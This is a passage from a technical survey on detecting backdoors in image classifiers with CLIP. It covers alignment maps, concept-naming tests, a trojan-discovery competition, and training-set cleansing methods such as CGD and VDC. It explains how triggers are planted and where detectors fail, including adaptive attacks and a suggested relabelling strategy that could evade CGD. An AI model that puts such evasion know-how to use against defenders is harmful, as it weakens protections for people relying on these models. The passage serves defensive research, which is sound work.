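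One test of the maps used a DeiT classifier's own output weights to find the ten ImageNet class names that best described each component. It then used CLIP's text embeddings to find the ten best names in CLIP's space. With one shared map, as in Text-to-Concept, 8% of the names matched. Separate maps raised this to 15.5%, and adding the penalty on stretching raised it to 18.5%. COMPALIGN is a clear improvement, but it recovers fewer than two names in ten, so its description of any single component is doubtful.

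Groups of components gave more useful results. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and classifiers often rely on the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds. For each of six models, Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the ten components most closely tied to location but not to birds, and replaced each one's contribution with its average. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose in every model, including from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT and from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP. The components identified through text descriptions therefore did affect the errors.

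Many components encoded the same feature, and a single component could encode several features. The method counts only direct contributions, so it can miss a component that acts mainly through later ones.

### Translating the features that decide a prediction

A description of everything in an image may not explain the classifier's prediction. When a classifier labels a photo "cat", Text-to-Concept might return "cushions" because the cat is lying on cushions. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses this example to introduce TEXTER, which isolates the features that determined the prediction before translating them. This step matters for detecting backdoors because a trigger can determine the prediction even if it occupies only a small corner of the image.

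TEXTER first uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the predicted class's score. This method raises the features from zero to their actual values in small steps and adds up each neuron's effect on the score. TEXTER then selects the six neurons with the largest contributions and generates a synthetic "concept image" that activates them strongly. It passes this image through the classifier and the same kind of affine map as before, here fitted on 20% of ImageNet's training images. Finally, it returns the closest matches from a list of 130 short descriptions, of which a language model writes 100 from the class name and a vision-language model writes 30 from the photo.

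For transformers, the mapping works only with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the features as a list eight times as long with only a tenth of the entries active, so that each entry tends to stand for something more specific. The standard vision transformer assigned 99% of the concept images to the class it had predicted for the original photo when the autoencoder was used, but only 11% without it. ResNet-50 did better without the autoencoder (92%) than with it (83%).

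TEXTER's descriptions are better on some tests but not on others. The table shows Yamauchi and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. The "random" column gives the results for descriptions drawn at random from the same list.

| Test | Random | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with TEXTER's concept images (higher is better) | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Match with the original photos (higher is better) | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
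| Class score as described regions are inserted (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Class score as described regions are deleted (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

The first test favours TEXTER because it uses TEXTER's own images as the standard, and the second favours Text-to-Concept, which is designed to describe the whole photo. The last two are fairer. They find the part of the photo that a description refers to and measure how much the classifier's score depends on it. TEXTER did best on both of these for all five networks in the study, while Text-to-Concept was often no better than chance. The margins are small, perhaps because the list contains only descriptions that suit the class or the photo, so even a random choice is reasonable. TEXTER also can't return a description that isn't on the list, and a list written for "airplane" is unlikely to mention a yellow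 sticker.

### CLIP as a stand-in for formal explanations

Canizales and colleagues use CLIP's space to edit the classifier's features and look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction.

To test a set of concepts, they map an image's features into CLIP's space, erase the chosen concepts there, map the result back and run the classifier's last layer on it. One of their erasure methods, which they call Ortho, finds the smallest change to a vector $z$ that sets its dot products with the erased concepts to zero and leaves the others alone. If the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors and $t$ lists the desired dot products, the edited vector is

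$$r = z - C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}\,(C^{\top}z - t),$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised form of the matrix inverse.

The experiments covered two convolutional networks and zero-shot CLIP, on RIVAL10 and satellite photos, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 everyday words. A single image could have hundreds of explanations, but ten or fewer usually covered every image in a group with the same outcome, such as all correctly classified ships. Some explanations made obvious sense, such as "harbour" for ships and "forest" for deer, but the most common ones for CLIP's correct answers on satellite photos of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal".

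Odd words like these could reflect unusual behavior in the classifier or errors in the translation, and checks by Canizales and colleagues suggest that translation errors are partly responsible. They trained separate detectors for a few concepts on the classifier's own features. In one check, which used a return map fitted to data, erasing "wheels" in CLIP's space lowered the wheel detector's score only from 0.92 to 0.79, while erasing "ears", which the pictures did not contain, lowered it to 0.84. When they computed the return map by inverting $W$ instead, erasing "wheels" raised the score from 0.93 to 10.6.

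The formal guarantee also depends on an assumption that is not always true. Testing every combination of concepts would take too long, so the search for abductive explanations assumes that restoring an erased concept never overturns a prediction that already holds. In tests that restored concepts at random, the prediction held in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the classifier and the group of images.

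### What a good fit establishes

A close fit means that much of what CLIP encodes about ordinary images is present in the classifier's features in linear form, which is why text can describe those features. CLIP may still miss some of what they contain, because the regression is fitted only to predict CLIP's embedding from the features, not to preserve all the information in them. Canizales and colleagues observed this loss of information with VGG19, an older network with 4,096 features. Mapping its features into CLIP's space and back, with nothing erased, cut the detector's score for horns from 0.99 to 0.44.

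Some loss is inevitable when the classifier has more features than CLIP has dimensions. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 512 must send at least 3,584 independent directions to zero. If $d$ is one of them, then

$$W(f(x) + \alpha d) + b = W f(x) + b$$

for any $\alpha$, so the mapped features stay exactly the same. The classifier's score for class $k$ nevertheless changes by $\alpha\, w_k \cdot d$, which can be large enough to change the prediction. For a ResNet-50, there are at least 1,536 such directions.

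The map may translate a feature arbitrarily if that feature is never active in the data used to fit it. Suppose one of the classifier's features responds only to a yellow sticker and is zero on every photo used to fit the map. The column of $W$ for that feature is always multiplied by zero, so any column fits the data equally well. When a sticker appears in a later photo, it may shift the mapped features in a meaningless direction. Real backdoor features probably overlap with ordinary ones to some extent, so only tests on backdoored classifiers can show whether the map exposes them.

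## Do mapped features reveal a trigger?

A defender could use an alignment map to look for a backdoor in two ways. The first is a naming test, in which the defender searches a list of text concepts for any that raise a class's score without good reason. If "spoon" strongly raises the score for "lawn mower", spoons may be a trigger. The test requires the classifier and the list, but no image that contains the trigger.

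In a mismatch test, the defender compares an image's mapped features with CLIP's own embedding of the same image:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(Wf(x) + b,\; E_{\text{img}}(x)\big).$$

The two vectors should be close if the classifier and CLIP represent the image similarly, so a large mismatch may indicate a trigger. The defender can run this check without a list of concepts, but only on an image that contains the trigger. Clean images also show some mismatch because no map is perfect, so a trigger is detectable only if its mismatch is clearly larger.

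### A classifier with three features

To see when a trigger would stand out, suppose a classifier has one feature for cats, one for planes and one that responds only to the trigger. A clean cat photo has the features (1, 0, 0) and a clean plane photo has (0, 1, 0). The score for "cat" is the cat feature. The output weights for "plane" are (0, 1, 1), so its score is the plane feature plus the trigger feature. CLIP's space has only two coordinates in this example, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "plane" at (0, 1). The trigger doesn't change CLIP's embedding of a cat photo, which is (1, 0) with or without it.

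The defender fits the map on clean photos. Leaving out the constant $b$, the result is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & p \\ 0 & 1 & q \end{pmatrix}.$$

The trigger feature is zero in every clean photo, so these photos determine the first two columns but not $p$ and $q$. Minimum-norm least squares, a common way to choose among solutions that fit equally well, gives the one with the smallest weights, so $p = q = 0$.

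Now the attacker adds the trigger to a cat photo. In case A, the trigger makes the network's earlier layers produce ordinary plane features. In case B, the trigger activates only its own feature.

| | Clean cat | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's features | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 0) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Scores for "cat" and "plane" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 3 |
| Classifier's prediction | cat | plane | plane |
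| Mapped features | (1, 0) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 0) |
| Nearest text anchor | cat | plane | cat |
| CLIP's own embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

In case A, the mapped features are closest to "plane" while CLIP's embedding is at "cat", so the mismatch exposes the trigger. In case B, the map discards the only feature that changed, so the triggered photo's mapped features are identical to a clean photo's. Yet the backdoor is stronger in case B, with a score of 3 for "plane". A defender could detect both backdoors by simply comparing the classifier's prediction with CLIP's.

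The outcome in case B also depends on how the defender computes the map. Gradient descent from random starting weights leaves the third column at its starting values, unless the training also shrinks unused weights. If that column started at (−0.2, 0.1), the triggered photo would map to (0.4, 0.3), with a mismatch of 0.2. The test might then raise an alarm, but the direction of the shift would depend on the random starting weights and would not help identify the trigger.

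### What clean images leave undetermined

The same holds for any number of features. Let $\mu$ be the average of the clean features, and let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace that the clean features span around that average. Every clean image then satisfies $(I-P)(f(x)-\mu) = 0$. If $W_0$ is the minimum-norm solution, the matrix

$$W = W_0 + N(I - P)$$

fits the clean data equally well for any $N$, with the constant adjusted to match. The clean images therefore determine nothing about how the map treats directions outside their subspace.

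Suppose a trigger changes an image's features by $\delta$, and $w_t$ holds the output weights of the target class. With the minimum-norm map, the mapped features change by $W_0P\delta$, while the score of the target class changes by

$$w_t\cdot\delta = w_t\cdot P\delta + w_t\cdot(I-P)\delta.$$

The last term can be large enough to decide the prediction, yet it has no effect on the mapped features. A defender who relies on the map therefore needs a separate check on how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the clean subspace:

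$$r(x) = \lVert (I-P)(f(x)-\mu)\rVert^2.$$

The three-feature example left out the constant, so $\mu$ is zero there and $P$ keeps the cat and plane features. The residual is then 0 in case A and 9 in case B, so each check detects the backdoor that the other misses. These conclusions follow from linear algebra, not from a published experiment, and they do not establish how often real backdoors resemble either case.

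Real features are noisier than those in the example, and few directions are completely unused. A more practical check would divide the squared deviation in each direction by the variance of clean images in that direction, so that a modest movement in a rarely used direction counts heavily. The same weighted distance appears in the standard formula for the uncertainty of a regression's predictions, so when an image has a high value, it is unusual for the classifier and the map is unreliable for it.

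A defender could also map an image's features into CLIP's space and back, then rerun the classifier's output layer. Canizales and colleagues use this round trip to erase concepts, but in case B it would change the prediction even if no concept were erased. The features (1, 0, 3) become (1, 0) in CLIP's space and return as (1, 0, 0), which the classifier labels "cat". But the round trip also damages ordinary features, so some clean predictions would change.

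The residual check doesn't use CLIP, so it can't identify what it detects, and an unusual but harmless photo could set it off. The map discards directions absent from CLIP's embeddings, and the check misses a trigger that uses those directions if they also occur in clean images. The weighted version would detect such a trigger only if it pushed the features unusually far.

An attacker who expects the check can try to avoid it by making the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) tested their defence against an adaptive attack of this type in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*. Without any defence, the trigger still sent 98.1% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class.

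### Which case do real backdoors resemble?

Adithya A and colleagues also provide some evidence for case A. They averaged the activations of each class's clean images to get a prototype, and measured how the trigger moved each class's average. They then compared this movement with the direction from the class's prototype to the target class's. In the later layers of a backdoored ResNet-18, the average cosine between the two directions was high. In the three-feature example, this cosine would be 0.71 in case A and 0 in case B.

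Even when the cosine is high, the movement can include a component that never appears in clean images. If the cosine were 0.8, for instance, 36% of the movement's squared length would lie in other directions. *Neural Antidote* (2025) describes movement of this kind in a CLIP model that had itself been backdoored with an attack called BadCLIP. Triggered images moved sharply towards the features of the target class, but they formed a cluster clearly separate from clean images of that class. The evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, and t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between clusters.

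The traffic-sign network in BadNets looks more like case B because some of its neurons fired only for the sticker. Clean signs would provide no data for mapping what those neurons represent. Real backdoors probably combine the two cases in proportions that depend on the attack and layer. A mismatch test would respond only to the part of the change that lies within the clean subspace.

### Naming a concept without example pictures

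The naming test grew out of testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. As *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) explains, an analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations, and the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector. Someone searching for an unknown trigger with TCAV would have to collect pictures of every candidate.

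In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) replaced the pictures with text. They trained a linear map $h$ from CLIP's space to the classifier's feature space, the reverse of Text-to-Concept's direction, and a second map $g$ back. Images have features in both spaces, so the training could compare each converted vector with the correct one. Text embeddings have no counterpart in the classifier, so for these the training only required that applying $h$ and then $g$ return roughly the original embedding.

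Once $h$ exists, a phrase $c$ gives a concept vector $h(E_{\text{txt}}(c))$. The classifier's sensitivity to the concept, for class $k$, is the rate at which the score of class $k$ changes as the features move along this vector. Because the last layer is linear, that rate is simply

$$S_{c,k} = w_k \cdot h\big(E_{\text{txt}}(c)\big),$$

where $w_k$ holds the output weights of class $k$. Testing a new idea therefore takes one pass through the text encoder and one dot product.

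This test needs some of the photos used to fit $h$ to contain the trigger, as the three-feature example shows. Suppose CLIP has a third coordinate for "sticker", so that a cat photo with the sticker has the embedding (1, 0, 1). If no photo used to fit $h$ contains a sticker, the minimum-norm map sends "sticker" to zero. The sensitivity is then zero in both cases, and the test misses the backdoor.

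If some of the photos do contain stickers, $h$ sends "sticker" to (0, 1.5, 0) in case A and to (0, 0, 3) in case B. With plane weights of (0, 1, 1), the sensitivities are 1.5 and 3, compared with 1 for the word "plane". The naming test can therefore reveal both kinds of backdoor, but only if the images used to fit the map, which need no labels, include the trigger or something that both models represent in the same way as the trigger. In practice, a few such images among thousands might not be enough for a good estimate.

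A concept can raise a class's score without being a backdoor trigger. For a clean ResNet-50, the ten concepts that most raised the score for "bucket" included "diaper pail" and "flower pot". The defender has to distinguish such ordinary associations from a trigger, either by judgement or by comparing the suspect classifier with a clean one.

Nicolson and colleagues used a clean comparison model in a test on chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had atelectasis (a collapse of part of the lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so atelectasis always came with a device in the remaining images. A classifier trained on this data could rely on the device much as a backdoored one relies on a trigger, although no attacker was involved. They used BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images, as the vision-language model and took 5,000 sentences from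 radiologists' reports as concepts.

Of the 50 sentences that most raised the score for atelectasis, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. The difference is large enough to reveal the bias, but without the second classifier for comparison, a defender might have mistaken even the normal result for a fault. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that irrelevant sentences could come from unexpected features in the classifier, errors in the map or noise in the gradients, but they could not tell which was responsible.

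Ordinary testing on data with the same bias would have hidden the problem, because the biased classifier's AUROC for atelectasis was 0.81 on that data, compared with 0.68 on the normal test set. The naming test worked, but conditions were favourable because support devices were common in the images used to fit the map.

### The trojan-discovery benchmark

A harder test is whether the defender can identify triggers that someone planted on purpose. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* to evaluate tools for interpreting neural networks. They planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in one ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it for two passes over a poisoned version of ImageNet. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

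| Type of trigger | What activates it | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | a small picture pasted into the photo | smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | the whole photo redrawn in a texture | elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | an object already in the photo | fork → "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

Each patch covered about 8% of the image. Casper and colleagues varied its colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network would learn the picture and not just a sharp outline. For each natural trigger, they relabelled about one photo in 1,500, choosing photos that already contained the object. These are clean-image attacks because only the labels were changed. Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on one class of image. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an "orangutan" but was meant to have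 no effect on other objects.

One study tested nine tools that generate or select images to reproduce whatever drives a network towards a class. For each tool, 100 people used the images to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly slightly less than half the time. One of the weakest tools was TABOR, which was designed specifically to reconstruct backdoor triggers. None of the tools worked for style triggers.

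This study used CLIP in place of the human judges to compare the generated images with the eight options. Its answers were worse and less consistent than people's, so any defence that relies on CLIP to interpret a synthetic image of a trigger may be unreliable.

Access to triggered images did not solve the problem either. Casper and colleagues also took photos containing the patches and tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Most methods often failed to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes, beat the edge detector consistently.

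### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became the basis of a public contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The network contained four more backdoors, each triggered by a natural object that the organisers kept secret. A spoon triggered the label "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". These backdoors were weak, with success rates between 17.6% and 40.0%.

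For TextCAVs, a language model wrote lists of words related to each ImageNet class. Nicolson measured how sensitive the backdoored network and a clean ImageNet network were to each word, then ranked the words by the difference. A high-ranked word raises the class's score in the backdoored network but not in the clean one. The method came third overall and was one of two whose guesses were correct for all four secret triggers.

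| Entry | Use of CLIP | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | maps words into the classifier's features | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RFLA-Gen2 | none described | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| FEUD | describes a synthesised trigger in words | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Prototype Generation | none described | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SNAFUE | none described | yes | no | no | no |

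Random guesses from an open vocabulary would almost never be right four times out of four, so TextCAVs must have picked up information about the triggers. But CLIP was not essential, since RFLA-Gen2 did equally well by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Both methods also compared the backdoored network with a clean one. With only five entries and four triggers, that could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, their success depends on a resource that many defenders lack. Anyone can download a clean ImageNet classifier, but a customer who has outsourced a specialised one may have nothing to compare it with.

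The secret triggers also suited the method. Spoons, chairs and potted plants appear in the background of many ordinary photos, so the images used to fit the map very probably contained them, and all four secret triggers have common names. Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people identify every patch and natural trigger in the benchmark. Style triggers remained hard to find, though. The benchmark deliberately left out triggers that people can't see. One of these, WaNet's slight warp, has no everyday name, so a list of nouns would be unlikely to describe it.

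Entrants also knew more than a real defender would. They knew that the network had backdoors, that the secret triggers were natural objects, and apparently which four classes to examine. The contest therefore measured how well they could name a trigger once they knew it existed. It included no clean networks that entrants could mistake for backdoored ones, so it gives no false alarm rate.

FEUD gives CLIP an actual image, so it doesn't depend on how an alignment map fitted on clean images treats unfamiliar features. It first synthesises a picture that drives the network towards the target class, with penalties that keep the picture from resembling the class itself. CLIP then helps to describe the picture, and a diffusion model uses the description to draw a clearer version. If the synthesised picture doesn't resemble the trigger, the description will be misleading; FEUD's output for the carrot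 was "basket".

### Triggers that nobody thought to list

A naming test can return only the concepts on its list. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) criticize concept tests in general for leaving unexamined whatever the expected concepts do not cover. Their method starts from the neurons instead. For each neuron, they find the images that activate it most strongly, crop them to the relevant region, pass the crops through CLIP's image encoder and average the embeddings. On ImageNet, 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average.

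They then compare each neuron's average with two lists of concepts, one of valid evidence for the task and one of known spurious cues. A neuron that matches neither list is considered unexpected and should be inspected. This could identify a neuron for a yellow sticker even if nobody had thought of stickers.

Whether such a neuron would stand out depends on the images. In a clean collection, the 30 images that activate it most strongly would be more or less arbitrary, because none contains the sticker. In the poisoned training set, they would mostly be the stickered images, and the crops would show the sticker. So although SemanticLens needs no alignment map, it has the same main limitation as one. A defender who still has the suspect training data should run SemanticLens on that data.

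More recent methods for translating features also fail in case B. TEXTER isolates the features behind a prediction before mapping them, but if clean images never activate an isolated feature, the minimum-norm map still sends it to zero. TEXTER also generates a picture of the isolated features, and passing that picture directly to CLIP's image encoder might work better. Yamauchi and colleagues, who developed TEXTER, evaluated it only on classifiers without backdoors.

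### No detection rates for alignment maps

No published study appears to measure how often an alignment map to CLIP detects backdoors on standard benchmarks. The TextCAVs results cover four secret triggers in a single network, and the chest X-ray test concerns one accidental bias. There seems to be even less evidence for the mismatch test. The SaTML contest has since moved to other models. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes the 2025 edition, in which entrants had to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast time series.

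The closest measured result comes from Unnervik and colleagues, who paired face-recognition networks in what was effectively a mismatch test without a vision-language model. They found low miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate, but these may not carry over to classifiers. Face recognition compares the embeddings themselves, so a backdoor that makes one person pass for another has to move the first person's embedding towards the second's, as in case A. A classifier's backdoor can instead act through a feature that only the output weights use.

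Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty, because shared implementations of the common attacks already exist. For each attack, they could set the mismatch threshold on clean images and report the share of triggered images above it, then do the same for the residual and for a plain comparison of the two models' predictions. The results would show how many real backdoors behave like case B, and whether mapping the features detects anything that comparing predictions would miss.

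## Can CLIP find poisoned images in a training set?

A defender who has the suspect training data can use CLIP without an alignment map, by checking whether each image fits its label. CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense (CGD), which Xu and colleagues presented at ACM Multimedia 2025, does this. In their scenario, the defender received the data from someone else and doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one.

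The defender first trains a classifier on the data as usual, so the classifier learns the backdoor if the data is poisoned. CGD scores each image with both CLIP and this classifier, and uses the scores to sort the images into a clean subset, a triggered subset and a remainder. It then retrains the classifier on the sorted data to remove the backdoor.

### Two scores for every image

For an image $x_i$ that the dataset labels $y_i$, rightly or wrongly, the two scores are

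$$S_i^{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad S_i^{\text{clf}} = -\log p_{\text{clf}}^{(5)}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Each score is the negative log-likelihood of the label. It is close to zero when the model assigns the label a very high probability, and it rises as that probability falls. The superscript 5 means the second score comes from the classifier after five epochs (passes over the training data).

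In the earlier example, CLIP gave a dog photo a probability of 99.7% for "dog" and 0.03% for "truck". The photo's CLIP score is 0.003 if the dataset labels it "dog" and 8.0 if an attacker has relabelled it "truck".

Xu and colleagues call these scores "entropy", and their appendix explains that the word refers to the label score. "Entropy" usually means Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the classes and doesn't depend on the label. For the dog photo, Shannon entropy is 0.02 whether the label is "dog" or "truck", so it could not reveal the relabelling.

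A high CLIP score is suspicious because it means the label doesn't fit the picture, while a low classifier score is suspicious because a trigger is easy to learn. CGD needs the classifier score for clean-label attacks, and in tests with three such attacks (LC, SIG and CTRL), the triggered images had low classifier scores from early in training. Using an early epoch presumably matters because a fully trained classifier fits nearly all its training images, so a low score would no longer help much to distinguish triggered images from clean ones.

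### Sorting images by rank

Raw scores vary between datasets, so CGD converts them to percentile ranks. Write $r_i$ for the share of the dataset that scores lower than image $i$. With the default thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1, the two subsets are

$$D_{\text{clean}} = \{x_i : r_i^{\text{CLIP}} \le 0.8 \ \text{ and } \ r_i^{\text{clf}} \ge 0.2\},$$

$$D_{\text{trig}} = \{x_i : r_i^{\text{CLIP}} > 0.9 \ \text{ or } \ r_i^{\text{clf}} < 0.1\}.$$

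An image enters the triggered subset if its CLIP score is in the highest tenth or its classifier score is in the lowest tenth. It enters the clean subset if its CLIP score is outside the highest fifth and its classifier score is outside the lowest fifth. The remaining images belong to neither subset. If the rules remove more images from some classes than from others, CGD repeats images in the clean subset to restore the original balance of labels.

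These rules largely fix the subset sizes in advance. The triggered subset always holds 10% to 20% of the data, depending on how many images meet both its conditions. The clean subset holds 60% to 80%, and held about 70% in the published tests.

Sorting is fast because CLIP needs no further training. On CIFAR-10 it took 60 seconds, after the suspect classifier had trained normally for 997 seconds. ASD and DBD, which build a reference from the suspect data, needed 4,702 and 17,672 seconds to split the same dataset.

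### Where each attack appears on the map

Each image has a position on a map given by its two ranks, with CLIP's score on the horizontal axis and the classifier's on the vertical. The table shows where the poisoned images from each family fall on this map for CIFAR-10, and the attack success rate (ASR) after the full defence when CGD sorts the images by one score or by both.

| Family | CLIP's score | Classifier's score | ASR, CLIP's score only | ASR, classifier's score only | ASR, both |
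|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | high | low | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Dynamic | mostly high | widely spread | 4.7% | 57.7% | 0.3% |
| Clean-label | like clean images | low | 46.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Clean-image | high | high (FLIP) or spread (GCB) | 3.6% | 38.7% | 0.2% |

Classic attacks stand out on both scores, so either one is enough to detect them. Clean-label attacks stand out only on the classifier's score. For clean-image attacks, even that score can be misleading. FLIP's poisoned images tend to have high scores, meaning they are hard for the classifier to learn, so a rule that flags low scores would miss them.

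Results differ between dynamic attacks. IAB adds altered images that should not activate the backdoor, so that the classifier can't rely on a crude version of the trigger. These images scatter over much of the map. SSBA adds no such images, and its poisoned images cluster much like those of a classic attack, even though its trigger varies from image to image.

The success rates measure the whole defence, including the retraining, rather than the share of poisoned images that the sorting found. This matters most for the clean-label result with CLIP's score alone. CLIP's score gives little information about whether these images are poisoned, yet the ASR fell from an average of 96.1% without a defence to 46.4%. The retraining probably caused at least part of that fall. But the contrast between the columns is large, and it matches the map in that each score fails on families that the other handles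 well.

### Most of the flagged images can be clean

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poison rate of 5% means 2,500 poisoned ones. The 10% of images with the highest CLIP scores amount to 5,000, and half of these are clean even if CLIP ranks every poisoned image above every clean one.

The classifier's condition adds more clean images to the triggered subset. If the 2,500 poisoned images are the only ones that meet both conditions, the subset has 7,500 images, two-thirds of them clean. At a poison rate of 1%, at least nine-tenths of the subset is clean. In a dataset with no poison, CGD still puts between 5,000 and 10,000 images in the triggered subset.

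CGD therefore determines how to treat each image during retraining, but it can't establish that an attack took place. Converting the scores to ranks discards how badly the worst labels fit, which might have helped. A defender who deleted the triggered subset would lose thousands of good images. Treating the subset as evidence of an attack would mean accusing every data supplier.

Clean images that CLIP misclassifies can also rank high. At the 89.8% accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured, CLIP would misclassify about 4,800 of the 47,500 clean images. Most poisoned images should still rank above these. If CLIP gives a blurry cat photo a 30% probability of being a cat, the photo scores only 1.2, while a clear dog photo labelled "truck" scores 8.0. Poisoned images are most likely to escape detection when CLIP gives their new label a fairly high probability, as it might for a cat relabelled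 "dog".

The fixed thresholds also rely on the poison being a small part of the data. If an attacker mislabelled 25% of the images, the fifth of images with the highest CLIP scores could not include them all. The rest would enter the clean subset unless the classifier's score excluded them.

Xu and colleagues report an average ASR after the full defence of 1.0% at a 1% poison rate and 0.2% at a 10% poison rate. The 10% results need some caution because, for seven of the eleven attacks, the undefended accuracy and ASR are identical to those in the main table for 5%. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce such matches. The two tables probably share some runs, and it isn't clear which poison rate those runs used.

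The SIG and LC results at a 10% poisoning rate also show a limit of sorting. The target class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so these clean-label attacks presumably alter every image in it, leaving no clean examples for a sorting rule to find. Without a defense, clean accuracy was 84.6% for SIG and 84.4% for LC, about what a classifier would achieve if it did well on nine classes and failed on the tenth. CGD reduced the ASR to 0.0% but left clean accuracy at 84.4%.

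### Is the clean subset clean enough?

Xu and colleagues tested the sorting separately from CGD's retraining by giving the clean subset to Fine-Pruning and three other defences that normally need trusted images. They ran each defence against all eleven attacks. The defences brought the ASR to 20% or less in 35 of the 44 combinations with CGD's subset, compared with 23 when they used genuinely clean images amounting to 5% of the training set.

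The second figure is higher partly because the subset was about 14 times as large as the set of trusted images. A fairer comparison used only a tenth of the poisoned dataset, from which CGD would select roughly 7% of the full set. The defences then succeeded in 25 combinations, about as many as with trusted images. So the images CGD selects are about as useful to these defences as a similar number of clean ones, although neither set made the weaker defences reliable.

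The method tolerates some error in the choice of thresholds. When Xu and colleagues varied them, the attack success rate after retraining, averaged over the eleven attacks, stayed low across a range of settings and was below 30% even in the worst one.

They also tested attackers who know how CGD works. Three attacks weakened SIG's clean-label trigger so that the classifier would not learn it too easily. One divided the pattern into 16 patches and hid half of them at random, another halved the pattern's opacity, and the third did both. CGD then left many triggered images out of the triggered subset, but these carried only faint traces of the pattern, and the ASR after retraining was at most 2.4%.

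Another attack mixed the features of two classes in one picture and labelled it as a third class. CLIP may confuse the two mixed classes, but the third still matches the picture poorly, so the CLIP score stays high. The ASR after retraining was at most 1.2%.

An attacker could exploit CLIP's confusions more directly by relabelling only images for which CLIP already gives the target class a fairly high score. The published adaptive tests don't include this attack. The attacker would be limited to a few classes and have fewer images to choose from, but a working backdoor may need only a few hundred images.

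### A guarantee with conditions

The appendix to the CGD paper gives a probabilistic guarantee for the scores. Suppose a dataset has $n$ poisoned images, and each has a probability $\alpha$ of falling on the wrong side of some cutoff, so that the score misses it. Then for any $\gamma > \alpha$, the probability of catching at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the poisoned images is in essence at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n(\gamma - \alpha)^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

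With 2,500 poisoned images and a miss probability of 5%, the score would have a 96% chance of catching at least 90% of them and would almost certainly catch at least 85%. The analysis also assumes that few clean images are flagged, since otherwise a defender could catch all the poison by flagging every image.

The guarantee assumes this separation between clean and poisoned scores. If the score separates the images well on average, random variation is unlikely to spoil the result in a large dataset. But the defender most needs to know whether the score separates them, and that depends on the attack and on how well CLIP handles the task.

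The formula is a Chernoff bound, which assumes the images are independent, meaning that missing one doesn't change the chance of missing another. The appendix presents it as validation of the approach, but it doesn't strictly cover CGD as Xu and colleagues implemented it. Their classifier scored the same images it trained on, so the scores aren't independent. The classifier learns a trigger only because many images share it, so the scores of those images tend to fall together. If it hasn't learned the trigger by the fifth epoch, it may miss nearly all the poisoned images at once.

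A defender could come closer to meeting the conditions by training the classifier on half of the data and scoring the other half, but would still have to assume separation. The classifier should still be confident about held-out triggered images, because a working backdoor applies to new images too.

### Questioning a model about the picture

CLIP's score compares an image with only the name of a class. Versatile Data Cleanser (*VDC*; Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks labels in more detail by asking a generative vision-language model questions about each image.

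For each label, VDC prepares a list of questions with expected answers. Two are general, such as a request to describe the image briefly. ChatGPT generates the others from the class name. For "airplane", a question might be whether the object in the image is designed for flying. VDC uses four of these specific questions for each CIFAR-10 label and six for each label in a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

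The vision-language model InstructBLIP then answers the questions for each image. VDC checks the answers to the specific questions by looking for "yes" or "no", and uses ChatGPT to check whether each answer to a general question fits the label. VDC flags the image if fewer than half of the answers are correct. A picture of a dog labelled "airplane" would fail most of the questions, whether or not it contains a trigger.

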